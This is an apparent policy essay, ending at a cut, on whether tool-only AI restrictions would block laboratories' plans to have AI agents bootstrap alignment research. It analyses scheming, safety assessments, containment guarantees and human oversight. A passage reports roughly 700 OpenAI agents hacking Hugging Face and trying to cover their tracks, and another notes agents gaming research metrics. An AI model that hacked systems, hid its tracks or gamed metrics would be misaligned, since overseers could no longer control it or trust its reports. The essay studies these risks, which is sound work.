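# Tool-only restrictions on AI and the plan to automate alignment research

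## The laboratories' plan, the tool-only proposal, and where they conflict

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check it. Several leading AI companies expect their work to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They do not yet have an alignment method they trust for systems that capable. Part of their plan is automated alignment research, in which AI systems would do most of the research that makes the next, more capable systems safe.

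Restriction advocates think that nobody should build the most powerful systems for now. Some of them want a tool-only rule, which would permit AI that remains a tool under human control and prohibit AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. But a machine that can do an alignment researcher's job with little help seems to fit the prohibited description. If so, governments can't adopt the rule without disrupting the companies' plan to automate alignment research.

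### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend donations to the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of very intelligent machines. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

A tool and an agent start with the same calculation, which uses a data set D to find the action A that would maximise some parameter P. The tool then reports A to a human, along with its probable consequences and other actions that scored well, while the agent carries A out. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He thought programmers could separate choosing an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software,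 and probably in much more intelligent programs too, so they could leave out the second step.

Karnofsky allowed for tools that were not completely passive. A tool would suggest how to collect more data if that would help, and people could let it skip particular rounds of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. So even in the original distinction, a system could have more or less autonomy, meaning freedom to choose and carry out steps without human approval. Today's coding agents are partly autonomous. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, among tasks agents completed successfully for the company's own researchers, more than half of those that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

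Karnofsky also had safety research in mind from the start. He wrote that a tool version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine whose abilities are roughly as broad as a human's or broader) could help so much with designing a safe agent that it might make all earlier theory on the subject moot. He was already proposing to use AI for alignment research, but as a tool rather than an agent.

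Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* that a tool can be as dangerous as an agent with a badly chosen goal. The best plan for a complicated goal may be a long sequence of commands, emails and payments that nobody can simply read and approve, so the human who has to judge it depends on the tool's summary. The danger arises if the designers get the standard for a good summary wrong. Armstrong added that an agent is much more useful than a tool for complex plans, some of which involve research and experiments. He gave this point one sentence in 2012, but it has since become a large part of the dispute.

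### The bootstrapping loop

OpenAI set out an early version of the companies' plan in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. The company believed that no known solution to alignment would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one directly was likely to be very difficult. It aimed instead to build and align a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than humans can. Such systems would work with humans, take over more and more of the research, and help make their own successors better aligned. Human researchers would move from producing research to reviewing it, which OpenAI believed to be substantially easier.

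Leike called the first system good enough to do this a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adopted the idea, calling it an "alignment MVP" and defining it as AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Carlsmith argues for aiming at the MVP first because building it is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and seems to him much easier. If humans could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also do so by building the MVP first, and probably faster. Humans may also be able to build the MVP even if they could never build an aligned superintelligence on their own.

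Developers then use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, a process called bootstrapping. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe it step by step in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and doubt that the plan is as safe as it looks, but their description is fair and modelled on proposals by Leike, Carlsmith and others.

1. Developers begin with an Agent 0 that is not scheming, which means that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
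2. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on alignment techniques for the next model, Agent N+1.
3. Humans and agents turn the results into a safety assessment, an estimate of P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1. It joins the workforce that aligns and assesses Agent N+2.
5. The loop repeats, and humans delegate a larger share of the research each time.

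The hope is that the gap in capability between neighbouring generations stays small, so that the extra research needed for Agent N+1 is always within reach of Agent N. A safety assessment in this loop has to cover more than scheming. Since Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, the people who approve it also need to know how likely it is that they can judge its research well enough to reach a sound verdict on Agent N+2. An honest agent whose work nobody can evaluate would break the chain too. (The obvious suspicion of circularity, with each generation helping to certify the next, is one that the plan's supporters have to answer.)

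In Bowkis and colleagues' sketch, the agents' role expands as N grows. Early on, humans choose the targets and research directions and put the safety assessment together themselves, while agents do tasks such as improving a model's score on an alignment measure or watching its outputs for bad behaviour. Later, the agents come up with new research paradigms and measures, and increasingly write the safety assessments. The humans by then resemble a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant.

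The companies rely on this plan to different degrees. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and points out that such a researcher could also work on safety and alignment. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Google DeepMind sees automating alignment research as a supporting tool, not the central goal. DeepMind described its approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still recommend as the best statement of their safety team's overall vision.

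Researchers have already tried part of this plan. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes automated alignment researchers, built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, that worked to reduce one known fault at a time, such as deception or flattery of the user.

### The tool-only rule

A tool-only rule is a law or agreement that permits tool AI and prohibits systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues for such a rule in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). According to the essay's website, nobody should build such systems until we can guarantee that they are secure, so the prohibition need not be permanent.

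Aguirre uses "tool" more broadly than Karnofsky did. A bot that bids in auctions is an agent by Karnofsky's distinction because it acts on its own, but Aguirre counts it as tool AI because it can do nothing else.

### The argument

Few authors set the plan and the rule side by side. The conflict between them comes out most clearly as a short argument, with premises drawn from both camps:

1. Making superintelligence safe takes more research than humans can do in the time available.
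2. AI that can supply this research must be capable, general and fairly autonomous.
3. A tool-only rule prohibits such AI.

Therefore, a tool-only rule blocks the laboratories' plan.

Carlsmith states premise 1 almost outright. He describes one feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, and another in which safe access to better AI speeds up the work of handling AI safely. If the first loop uses huge amounts of fast machine labour while the second depends on slow, scarce human labour, humans run out of time. He adds that the premise fails if alignment turns out to need only a little work or if developers hold back enough on capabilities.

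Premise 2 is partly an inference. An alignment MVP is capable and general by definition, at least across everything that alignment researchers do, but it is less clear how autonomous it must be. Carlsmith says that an alignment MVP does not require humans to hand over the research; they might monitor the work and step in only when they find a problem. The system would still have a lot of autonomy by the definition above, since most steps would go ahead without anyone's approval. The agents in the later stages of Bowkis and colleagues' loop would have more.

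Premise 3 is an inference from the content of the rule and depends on two vague words. The AI required in premise 2 is "fairly" autonomous, while the rule prohibits AI whose autonomy is "high". If an AI can be fairly autonomous without being highly autonomous, premise 3 does not follow and the argument fails.

The conclusion that the rule blocks the plan follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 explains why that matters. If humans could do the research in time, losing the automated researchers would be little more than an inconvenience. Concluding that the rule is a mistake requires one more assumption, that somebody will build superintelligence fairly soon anyway. A tool-only rule prohibits superintelligence as well as the automated researchers, so if everyone obeyed it, the research would have no deadline.

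### Four ways to answer it

A person can deny any of the premises, or accept the conclusion and be glad of it. Some of these answers are compatible. For example, someone who thinks the time pressure is a choice can also be glad that the rule blocks the plan. But it is inconsistent to hold both that the rule permits the research and that the rule rightly blocks it. Aguirre's writing contains material for all four answers, and which of these two it supports depends on exactly what the rule prohibits.

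**One reply is to deny premise 1.** Aguirre attributes the time pressure to companies that want to automate human labour and nations that fear their rivals, and he thinks superintelligence is far from inevitable. He argues that governments could stop the race and give human researchers as long as they need. If people wait until they can build such systems safely, he adds, almost everyone still gets the benefits later, whereas a rushed attempt could end in catastrophe. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important but doubts that the world will manage a sustained global pause. He lists other ways out, such as an easy alignment problem, slow AI progress, or the emulation of human brains in software, but thinks it unwise to rely on any of them.

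The pace also causes some discomfort inside the companies. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) on his blog, Pachocki writes that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. The passage treats the pace as something people can choose, but it does not reject premise 1, and OpenAI is still working towards its automated researcher.

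**One response is to deny premise 2 by arguing that tools are enough.** Karnofsky took this position in 2012, and Aguirre takes it now. In the "Engineering the future" chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that science does not need artificial scientists because it already has human ones, who would do far more with powerful tools. For safety, he hopes for AI-powered software that could help prove mathematically that a program has some property, such as that a human can shut it down.

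OpenAI made a similar reply in its 2022 plan, arguing that "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains would be enough, and that language models suited the work partly because they are not independent agents out of the box. The company's target has since moved. The Decoder described the 2028 goal as a fully autonomous researcher, although OpenAI itself now writes of one that works under human supervision. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which does not argue for any prohibition, also supports this reply. It reports that AI research agents still get their best results when they work with human researchers, and that humans matter most in coming up with ideas. Armstrong's remark about research and experiments counts against this reply.

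**One could deny premise 3 and argue that the rule can permit the research.** Aguirre's rule allows general systems at human but not superhuman level, and "oracles" that answer questions without acting. It also allows composite systems whose parts each fall well short of AGI, provided that humans keep strict control of the whole. A company could try to fit its automated researchers into one of these categories, probably by describing them as "under human supervision", although this is a guess about how a company would argue and not a position that OpenAI has taken. The alignment MVP would be hard to classify because Carlsmith sets its bar at the level of top human experts, and Aguirre's definition of full AGI starts where all three properties match top human capability.

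Lawmakers could also write an explicit exemption for safety research. The closest thing in Aguirre's essay is a tiered scheme that would require developers of the most capable systems to provide extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before they start building.

One response is to accept that the plan should be blocked. Aguirre considers AI that matches human researchers at AI research a critical threshold, because runaway growth in capability is then likely. An automated alignment researcher with the general skills of an AI scientist would meet or exceed that threshold, so a rule that stops companies from building one would be working as intended. Aguirre does not explicitly apply his argument to alignment research, but this conclusion follows closely from what he says. He also thinks that many of the dangers, including the concentration of power in a few companies or governments,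 would remain even if someone solved alignment.

Bowkis and colleagues offer some of the best support for tool-only restrictions, though they don't call for prohibition. They argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments even if none of the agents is scheming, and they respond with a list of research problems to solve. In 2022, OpenAI listed a related worry among the limitations of its own plan. By the time a model is capable enough to help alignment researchers at all, it may also be capable of serious harm if it isn't already well aligned.

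## What a tool-only rule would prohibit

Whether a tool-only rule would stop automated alignment research depends on its wording. Aguirre, who has proposed detailed wording, wants to ban systems that use more than a set amount of computing power. Below that amount, his licensing scheme would let a company build a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system if it could guarantee the system was safe. He doesn't think anyone can do that yet. The scheme would therefore in effect prohibit such systems today, but a company could in principle get a licence for an automated researcher later.

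### The three properties

Aguirre defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and tasks, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. All three come in degrees, so a law needs a cut-off. In an appendix he explains when a system counts as "strong" in each:

- **Autonomy:** it can carry out many-step tasks or complex actions that matter in the real world without significant human oversight, or people could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify. GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, does not.
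- **Generality:** it handles a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 qualify. GPT-4 does not.

"Strong" is a lower standard than Aguirre's standard for full AGI, so a system can be strong in all three properties without being full AGI. No single human meets his standard for full AGI.

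The essay is unclear on one point that matters here. In the main text, Aguirre proposes to prohibit full AGI and superintelligence and to manage the systems just below them. But his table of licensing tiers has no separate row for full AGI, and only systems over a compute limit face an outright ban:

| Tier | Systems in it | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
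| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a low enough risk of major harm |
| RT-4 | Over a compute limit | Ban until countries agree to lift the limit | Same ban |

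A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For a system in RT-3, it must cover cybersecurity, resistance to misuse, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and alignment with human values. The prohibition in the essay most likely comes from requiring these guarantees. Aguirre expects that companies facing these requirements and heavy liability will not develop full AGI until they can make it controllable. He wants approval to be required before training because once a system is built, there is enormous pressure to use it.

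Requiring an automated alignment researcher to be aligned isn't quite circular, even though its developers want it precisely because they haven't solved alignment. The licence would require an aligned human-level system, and Carlsmith also wants the alignment MVP to be safe before anyone relies on it. Aguirre's scheme and the bootstrapping plan differ over how much proof is needed and when. Developers following the bootstrapping plan would train the system and then estimate how dangerous it was, whereas under Aguirre's scheme they would need an approved safety plan before training it.

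### Compute limits and liability

The flat ban would prohibit any AI output that depends on more than 10²⁷ FLOP of computation (a FLOP is one addition or multiplication) and any system that runs faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. No existing model had reached the first limit when Aguirre published the essay in March 2025.

Aguirre counts more compute than the usual training figure does. His total includes the compute used to train every model that contributed to an output, to prepare the data, and to generate any earlier AI outputs that fed into it, back to the point where a human made a significant change. Failed training runs don't count if a human chose to discard them. Aguirre doesn't explain what happens when an AI discards them, which an automated researcher would do routinely.

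This way of counting matters for long unattended projects. If no human changed anything, a system running at the speed limit would use up its allowance of 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Two days at that speed would use less than 2 per cent of the allowance.

It is harder to tell how many automated researchers the speed limit would permit. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text as fast as a human, so the limit would allow a connected team of 10,000 to 100,000 researchers. But he also estimates that o3, when scaled to human speed, used roughly 10²⁰ FLOP per second on a set of abstract puzzles, and at that rate the limit would allow only one researcher.

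Aguirre aims these limits at superintelligence. He concedes that they probably won't prevent an AGI that could do serious damage unless they are quite low, and that better algorithms may eventually make them irrelevant. Regulators would enforce the limits through the specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make. A chip could be designed to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its permission remotely.

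For AGI he relies on the licensing tiers and, until agencies exist to run them, on liability. Anyone who builds or operates a system high in all three properties would face strict liability, paying for the harm it causes even if nobody shows that they were careless. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that the system is weak, narrow, passive, or well below the compute limits, or that it comes with sufficient guarantees. To count as passive, a system must have very little ability to act or do complex multistep tasks without direct human control, even after modest modification.

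A footnote in the essay might affect alignment research more than any of this. In it, Aguirre says he thinks it would be wise to forbid some kinds of AI development as intrinsically dangerous, including systems that can autonomously improve themselves and AI that is deliberately deceptive and malicious. A team of agents that trains its own successor comes close to the first kind. Human alignment researchers sometimes train a deceptive model on purpose to test whether their methods would catch it. Read literally, the footnote could prohibit some of that work too, even though it involves no automated researcher.

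Aguirre wouldn't regard the end of bootstrapping as a loss, because he thinks it cannot work. He compares it to a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover may seem to go well, but the company will do what the fern wants only as far as the people running it happen to care about ferns. The comparison leaves out the safety assessments, which are meant to check the work between steps of the bootstrapping loop.

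### Meaningful human control

Aguirre would also permit quite powerful and general systems that stay under "meaningful human control". People must play a central part in what such a system does and make the important decisions themselves. Wherever the system acts by itself, its developer must guarantee limits on what it can do.

By a guarantee he means a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that probability. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures of this kind, such as the mean time between failures. The developer of a research agent might have to show that the chance of it reaching the open internet during a year's work is below one in a million. (The figure is only an illustration. Aguirre leaves the acceptable level of risk to the authorities.)

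Testing alone could hardly support such a small number, because it would take millions of trials in which the agent behaved as it does in real use. Mathematical proof could support it, and Aguirre hopes AI will make such proof easier. He writes that people can so far prove only simple properties of quite short programs, but he thinks the method might extend to the software wrapped around an AI, and even to the AI itself.

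The safety assessments in the bootstrapping loop are also probabilities backed by evidence, but they concern whether the next agent is scheming. A guarantee about a barrier may be much easier to get, because nobody needs to know what an agent wants to prove that it can't open a particular network connection. But such a proof doesn't show whether the agent's research is correct. An agent could stay inside its barrier and still produce a mistaken argument that its successor is safe.

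### Composite systems

Aguirre's discussion of composite systems, whose parts each fall well short of AGI, might offer the best case for allowing an automated laboratory under a tool-only rule. Aguirre allows the whole system to be highly general and highly capable, provided people can monitor and understand how the parts work together. That requirement should take priority even if the models could communicate more efficiently in a form people can't follow.

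An alignment laboratory built this way might use one model to search the literature, another to suggest experiments and a third to write code. A human would choose which experiments to run, and an ordinary program would run each one within a fixed budget. No part of the system could do an alignment researcher's job by itself.

Teams of AI agents often look like composite systems, with a planner, a programmer and a reviewer. Aguirre's allowance wouldn't cover a team whose members are all copies of the same general model with different instructions, because each member is about as close to AGI as the whole team. He expects compute limits to push developers towards real composites, which take more engineering work than one huge network.

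### Other places to draw the line

*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that governments start with measures intended to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build international institutions to keep those measures in place, and finally develop the science for transformative AI under human control. The initial measures include bans on AIs that improve other AIs or can escape their environment, and licences for models over a certain size.

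The ban on AIs improving AIs is a problem for alignment research because aligning a model usually means changing it. An AI that retrains another model to lie less often is arguably improving it, even under close human supervision. In an online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one commenter objected that the ban would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The plan's authors replied that it covers only "found systems", meaning programs that developers find through mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. That exempts ordinary software but not large language models, which are all found systems.

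Aguirre also endorses the ControlAI plan, which relies on categorical prohibitions and would send all frontier development through a single international body. He thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, describes a tool-only world but not a law that would produce it. *Two new AI futures mapped out* introduces the institute's two scenarios for 2035, and Aguirre was among the people who gave input on them. In the Tool AI scenario, people get many of the benefits they expected from AGI from powerful, controllable systems with limited agency. The institute presents the scenarios for criticism and doesn't endorse or predict either one. Beatrice Erkers, who runs the programme behind them, discusses the trade-off between safety and speed in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans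 in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). The Tool AI scenario is useful for thinking about what people might do with tools, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide whether a particular research agent is a tool.

Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways humans can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if they complete the task. Microsoft planned to take comments for six weeks and then use the code in training. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is 37 pages long and that Microsoft intends it to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

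These requirements limit a model's conduct, not its capability. Microsoft is trying to build superintelligence, although the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that it would have to sacrifice some capability to keep humans in control. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Executive Vows To Halt AI Work If It Imperils Humanity* reports that Suleyman also promised to stop developing any system that might "run away from us". An automated alignment researcher that followed the rules on conduct could comply with the code even if it were high in all three of Aguirre's properties. Aguirre would want more. Training a model to accept shutdown doesn't establish how likely it is to do so when it matters.

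### Five research aids

Suppose an alignment team wants to use five AI systems, all below the compute limits. Aguirre doesn't classify these cases, so the results below are inferences from his definitions.

| Research aid | Strong in | Likely tier | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature-search model | Intelligence at most | RT-0 or RT-1 | Its narrow scope |
| Proof assistant | Intelligence | RT-1 | Its narrow scope |
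| Strong model that answers single questions | Generality, intelligence, perhaps autonomy | RT-2 or RT-3 | Whether people could easily make it autonomous |
| Coding agent whose changes a human approves | Generality, intelligence, perhaps autonomy | RT-2 or RT-3 | Whether the approval is significant oversight, and how easily people could remove it |
| Agent team that runs experiments unattended for two days | All three | RT-3 | The lack of oversight |

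A tool-only rule would clearly let the team train the literature-search model without asking permission, because the model only finds and ranks papers. It may do this better than any librarian, but AlphaFold also outperforms people at its one task, and that doesn't make it general. If the "search model" is really a general chatbot with access to a database, however, the rule would treat it like the model that answers questions.

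A proof assistant checks that each step of a mathematical proof follows from the steps before it. The checker is ordinary software, so a tool-only rule would only need to classify the AI model that suggests the steps. That model might try thousands of steps unsupervised, and Aguirre's definition of autonomy doesn't make clear whether a long task counts if it is purely mathematical. It seems not to, since he describes the Go-playing program AlphaGo as narrow and very controllable, even though it also chooses long sequences of moves by itself. He would probably want to permit proof assistants in any case, because he hopes that software of this kind will supply his guarantees.

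A tool-only rule is hard to apply even to a model that answers single questions. A researcher might ask such a model why an experiment failed, read the answer and decide what to do. Aguirre gives this kind of "oracle" as an example of tool AI, and it appears to be strong only in generality and intelligence. But a system also counts as autonomous if people could easily make it autonomous, and a programmer can often turn a question-answering model into an agent by feeding its answers back to it and letting it run commands.

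Aguirre admits in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily turn autonomous. He suggests training models with a weakened ability to plan, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either could make the model worse at helping with research, where "what should we try next?" is one of the most useful questions. A company might instead promise to offer the model only for single questions. That probably wouldn't be enough, because Aguirre wants regulators to assume that people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model, and that even closed models will spread unless their security is very good.

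The same problem is more serious for the coding agent, which is already an agent and is limited only by the approval step. Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants among his examples of tool AI, so he clearly means to permit some of them, but his definition of autonomy may not permit this one. If people can remove the approval step by changing a setting, they could easily make the agent work without oversight, which would put it in RT-3.

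How much oversight an approval step provides depends on what the human approves. Someone who reads every short change before it takes effect is exercising real oversight. This is much less clear for someone who receives 5,000 lines of code after six hours and checks only that the tests pass. Aguirre worries that the human's role will shrink in this way to clicking "yes, go ahead". He thinks meaningful control requires the human to make the key decisions, but he doesn't specify which decisions in a research project are key. Choosing the hypothesis surely counts, while choosing a learning rate (a setting that controls how fast a model changes during training) probably doesn't, although a bad choice can ruin an experiment.

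The agent team is the clearest of the three difficult cases. It plans experiments, writes and runs code, and interprets the results for two days without human involvement. If the agents are built on an expert-level general model, as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are, the team is strong in all three properties, so its developers would need approval before training it and a safety case before using it. Calling the team a composite system wouldn't change this, because humans would still have no part in its decisions for those two days, whatever its components were.

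A sealed computer cluster could make a guarantee easier to obtain, but the developers would still have to show how unlikely the agents were to escape, and there is a discouraging precedent. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks, The Indian Express reports. Suleyman called the incident "a warning shot." Sealing the cluster also wouldn't settle whether the team counts as autonomous. Its experiments would take place entirely inside computers, like AlphaGo's games, but their results could determine how a company trains its next model, which matters in the real world.

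The team could also give up some of the two days and have a human choose each experiment or review the results every few hours. Aguirre doesn't specify how many steps or hours can pass before oversight stops being significant, so a regulator would have to decide how many of these interruptions are enough.

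## How much autonomy alignment research needs

How much autonomy alignment research needs depends mostly on how fast it has to go. An agent team that had to stop for human approval every few hours would work more slowly, but it might still be very useful. Speed is the main reason OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic give for why AI might take over alignment research. In their main statements from 2022 to 2026, none of them argues that the research is impossible if the AI needs approval to act.

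### What the laboratories have said

OpenAI's 2022 plan required little autonomy. It proposed using "narrower" systems and language models that "aren't independent agents", and OpenAI said the models wouldn't need unrestricted internet access because much of the work involves only text and code. The plan also aimed to hand over almost all the mental labour of alignment research. These aims are compatible because a system can do nearly all the thinking and still wait for a person to approve what happens next.

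A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a bigger target. In it, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, announced a four-year project to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of compute. They explained how they would train and test this researcher, but not how much it would do on its own.

Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that he wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks in alignment research, including decisions about which experiments to run. But he thought humans should always stay in the loop somehow, even once they could no longer understand everything the AI was doing.

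Google DeepMind was more tentative. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the company considers it plausible that automated research will speed up AI progress until people have very little time to notice and fix new problems. In that case, DeepMind might give AI more of the safety work, and it thinks it could adapt its present approach to the task of building an AI safety researcher.

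By 2026 the companies were describing tools they already used. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's model Claude wrote almost all research code and could mostly autonomously carry out standard procedures, such as testing a model. He also expected large gains even if people still had to make every decision that required good research judgement. In August Anthropic wrote that automating alignment research becomes increasingly important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace. This argument supports automation but doesn't settle how often a human should approve the work.

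OpenAI's September 2026 account describes an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Pachocki, in an essay published the same day, comes closest to arguing that autonomy is necessary. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how an AI's behaviour will carry over from training to unfamiliar situations, and he thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI. But that is a reason to want more capable AI, and a very powerful model that only answered questions might provide that help. He also says OpenAI has to focus on AI that improves AI, but his reason is that the company would otherwise fall behind the frontier. He considers keeping people involved the core challenge of automated research.

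The companies have found autonomy useful and now rely on it more, but they have never argued that alignment research requires it. Their increased reliance since 2022 probably reflects their models' improved abilities. Restriction advocates who want to deny premise 2 can find a fair amount of support in the companies' own statements.

### The cost of approval at each stage

Requiring a human to approve every step of a research project would hinder some kinds of tasks much more than others.

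Requiring human approval for the choice of research question has little downside, because a project involves few such choices and people still seem to be good at them. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Meta's researchers had an agent design tests for other AI agents. Without human direction, its tests were too easy. Detailed direction made them harder, roughly halving the test-takers' scores, while a one-sentence brief hardly helped. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that starting from human ideas didn't improve the agents' results. In that study, the fault to reduce was already specified and the agents could measure their progress. Meta's agent had to work out what was worth measuring, which is closer to choosing a research question.

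Fortune (2026) reported that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the work OpenAI's researchers hand to agents. OpenAI measured that share in tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes, and a decision takes far fewer tokens than the code that implements it. Agents may therefore influence plans more than the figure suggests, which weakens it as evidence that people still do the planning.

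How much time an AI can save people on reading depends on what they have to approve. Approving a list of papers takes a minute, but if someone has to read each paper to approve the AI's summary of it, the AI saves no time. The same is true of transcripts of a model's behaviour in tests, most of which Claude now reads for Leike's team. People could check a sample, but then most of the reading would go ahead without approval. It's hard to see why a tool-only rule should forbid that, since reading a transcript doesn't change anything outside the AI.

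A colleague can review an experiment's design in perhaps 15 minutes. This review adds little delay unless the project needs hundreds of designs and each one depends on the result of the last experiment.

A strict approval rule would hurt research most at the stage of running experiments. An agent writes some code, gets an error, fixes it, starts again, sees that the model isn't learning and changes a setting. Each step is trivial, and there may be hundreds in a day. If a job crashes at 2 a.m. and the agent has to wait until 9 a.m. for permission to restart it, the computers stand idle for seven hours. Researchers couldn't simply watch the agents work either, because by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Under a better rule, a human would approve the whole experiment, with a limit on time and compute, and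 the agent would handle the details. That gives the agent some autonomy, though much less than a team that also chooses its next experiment would have.

Approving an interpretation takes longer, because to do it properly the human has to look at the data and consider what else might explain them. This could easily take several hours per paper. Some of that time is well spent, since a mistake at this point can misdirect all the later experiments.

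The last task is to judge the whole body of research, as in the safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues describe. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) argues that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. If people hand everything over, the AI they hand it to is the last thing they align, whether or not it shares their aims. It also argues that humans need to stay involved to judge well, because leading models have shown new safety failures in the past two years that people may not have clearly anticipated. This is a good argument against removing people from the final decision, but it doesn't show that they need to approve each restarted job.

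### Which kinds of research can run unattended

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, and these categories are also a good guide to how much an AI can do unattended.

He calls the easiest kind "number go up". The researchers have a clear measure, such as how often a model flatters its users, and try to improve it. An agent could try 500 variations overnight and show a human the best three in the morning. If it had to ask before each one, it would lose most of its advantage, and the human would add little because the measurement already does much of a reviewer's job. (The agent may also find ways to raise the number by cheating, so somebody does have to look at the winners.)

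What Carlsmith calls normal science involves fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted or what a hypothesis predicts. Humans have a good record of answering these in fields like biology and physics, where they can test ideas by experiment or check the mathematics. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in this group, such as the discovery that language models trained to write insecure code become misaligned in other ways.

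He points out that alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists because their experiments run at the speed of computers. But this speed also means that waiting for human approval delays them relatively more. A 15-minute approval adds almost nothing to a three-month biology experiment, but it more than doubles the time needed for a ten-minute alignment experiment.

Carlsmith defines conceptual research as work that people can't test by experiment or formal proof at the time they have to judge it, so they can only think and argue about it. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't qualify, even though it was a huge conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. In alignment, Carlsmith counts work on overall strategies, on safety cases and on the ways an AI might become dangerous.

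Autonomy seems to help least with conceptual research, which produces arguments. A model that answers single questions can write an argument. An agent that worked unattended for two weeks might write 400, but someone would still have to decide which were good, and people are much less reliable at judging arguments than at judging experiments.

Carlsmith expects that making superintelligence safe will take a lot of conceptual research. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances, mostly by doing much more of the experimental work they already do. If he is right, the most important research in the near term is experimental, which is also the kind that gains most from letting agents run unattended.

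Experiments might even help with the conceptual part. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who can't spot them, and testing whether help from an AI changes that. Automated researchers could run many versions of this experiment to find out which kinds of help work. Leike thinks research judgement, or "taste", may be hard to automate, and suggests that models could instead try a large number of things, including many that a person with good taste would reject, then filter the results and repeat the interesting experiments many times. This would work badly under a rule that required approval for every attempt, because it depends on attempts being so easy to run that nobody needs to choose between them.

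### Long projects without long-term goals

An AI could also work on a long project without having long-term goals. This matters because Carlsmith thinks scheming requires an AI that plans, understands its own situation and has long-term goals. He has met people who believe that any AI capable of science at the level of top humans would be a schemer by default.

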